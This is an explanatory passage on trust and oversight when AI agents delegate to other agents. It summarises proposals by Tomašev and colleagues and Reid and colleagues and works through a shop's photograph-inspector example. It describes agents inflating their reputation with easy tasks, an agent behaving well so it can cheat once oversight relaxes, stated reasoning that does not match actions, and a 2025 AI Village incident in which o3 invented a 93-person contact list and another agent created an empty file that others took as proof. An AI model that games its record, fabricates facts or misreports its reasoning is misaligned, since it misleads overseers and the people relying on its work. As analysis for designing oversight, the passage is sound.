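Orchestrators would need better evidence than labels to choose well among unfamiliar agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose using reputation, which they define as an agent's public, verifiable history. They define trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets for a particular task, so an agent with an excellent reputation may still fall below the threshold for a dangerous task.

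Under this proposal, a delegator gives an agent more authority as its reputation grows. A low-trust agent faces mandatory oversight and caps on the value of its transactions, while a highly reputable one works with minimal intervention. For routine, reversible work, an agent with a good enough reputation could get standing permissions. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, an agent would get access only for the current task, with a person's approval where appropriate.

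Tomašev and colleagues recognise that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. Suppose an inspector judges 1,000 easy photographs and gets 999 right, then judges ten skilful forgeries and gets six right. Its overall accuracy is 99.5%, but it misjudged four of the ten forgeries, which are the cases the shop most needs help with.

Tomašev and colleagues mainly propose keeping a separate record for each skill, as Chishti and colleagues do, but in a portfolio of signed credentials. The portfolio wouldn't separate easy photographs from hard ones unless the credentials did, and an issuer that wants to attract agents has little reason to be so specific. They also suggest judging how an agent works, including whether it explains its reasoning clearly and follows safety rules. Clear explanations are even weaker evidence than the portfolio because, as Tomašev and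 colleagues point out, a model's stated reasoning may not match what it did.

They also propose a rule that avoids some of this dependence on reputation, which is to delegate a task only when the delegator can verify the result precisely. If it can't, it should divide the task further until it can check each part. For example, a shop would find it hard to verify a decision about whether a customer deserves a refund, but it can easily check a serial number read from a photograph against its own records. Some judgments are hard to divide this way. Checking also costs money, so for a $20 refund it may be cheaper not to delegate at all.

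The proposal includes no experiments. Its most doubtful feature is that a better reputation brings an agent less oversight as well as more authority, which helps an agent that behaves well in order to cheat later. The shop could instead give the inspector more work for a good record while keeping the rate of hidden tests the same.

### One organisation, a federation and an open system

How much of this the shop can enforce depends on who controls the other agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the least governance that any two agents in the system share. The table applies these settings to the photograph inspector.

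| Setting | Who makes the rules | What trust can rest on | If the inspector delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The shop, for every agent | Provenance: the shop knows where each agent came from | The shop can forbid it or test the subagent itself |
| Federation | The members jointly, or a mediator such as a marketplace | The shared agreement, and the identities and records that support it | The agreement can require disclosure and signed records |
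| Open system | Nobody | Whatever the shop can verify, and otherwise nothing | The shop may never find out |

Agents of known origin can still make false statements, even within one organisation. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for it while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The operator knew every agent involved, but the agents had no record of who had created the file and on what evidence.

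A single organisation can fix such a problem alone. In a federation, each member can inspect only its own agents, so the members need shared identities and compatible logs. They may also need time to undo mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. A manager could cancel an order made within the company, but because this deal is with an outside seller, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again just before the purchase would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have limited the damage.

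An open system may have no process for resolving disputes. Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any unfamiliar agent could be an adversary, because good behaviour is easy to fake. An organisation can restrict its own agent to a narrow set of actions, or join others in adopting voluntary standards for identity and reputation. The standards would allow more ambitious work, but the infrastructure behind them is immature, and the agents it is supposed to assess may be able to manipulate it. For now, narrow limits are safer for anything that handles money.

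A shop can enter an open system without meaning to. Reid and colleagues warn that a service designed for human customers starts dealing with an outside agent as soon as a customer uses one. The refund agent may already be exchanging emails with software whose owner has told it to get back as much money as possible.
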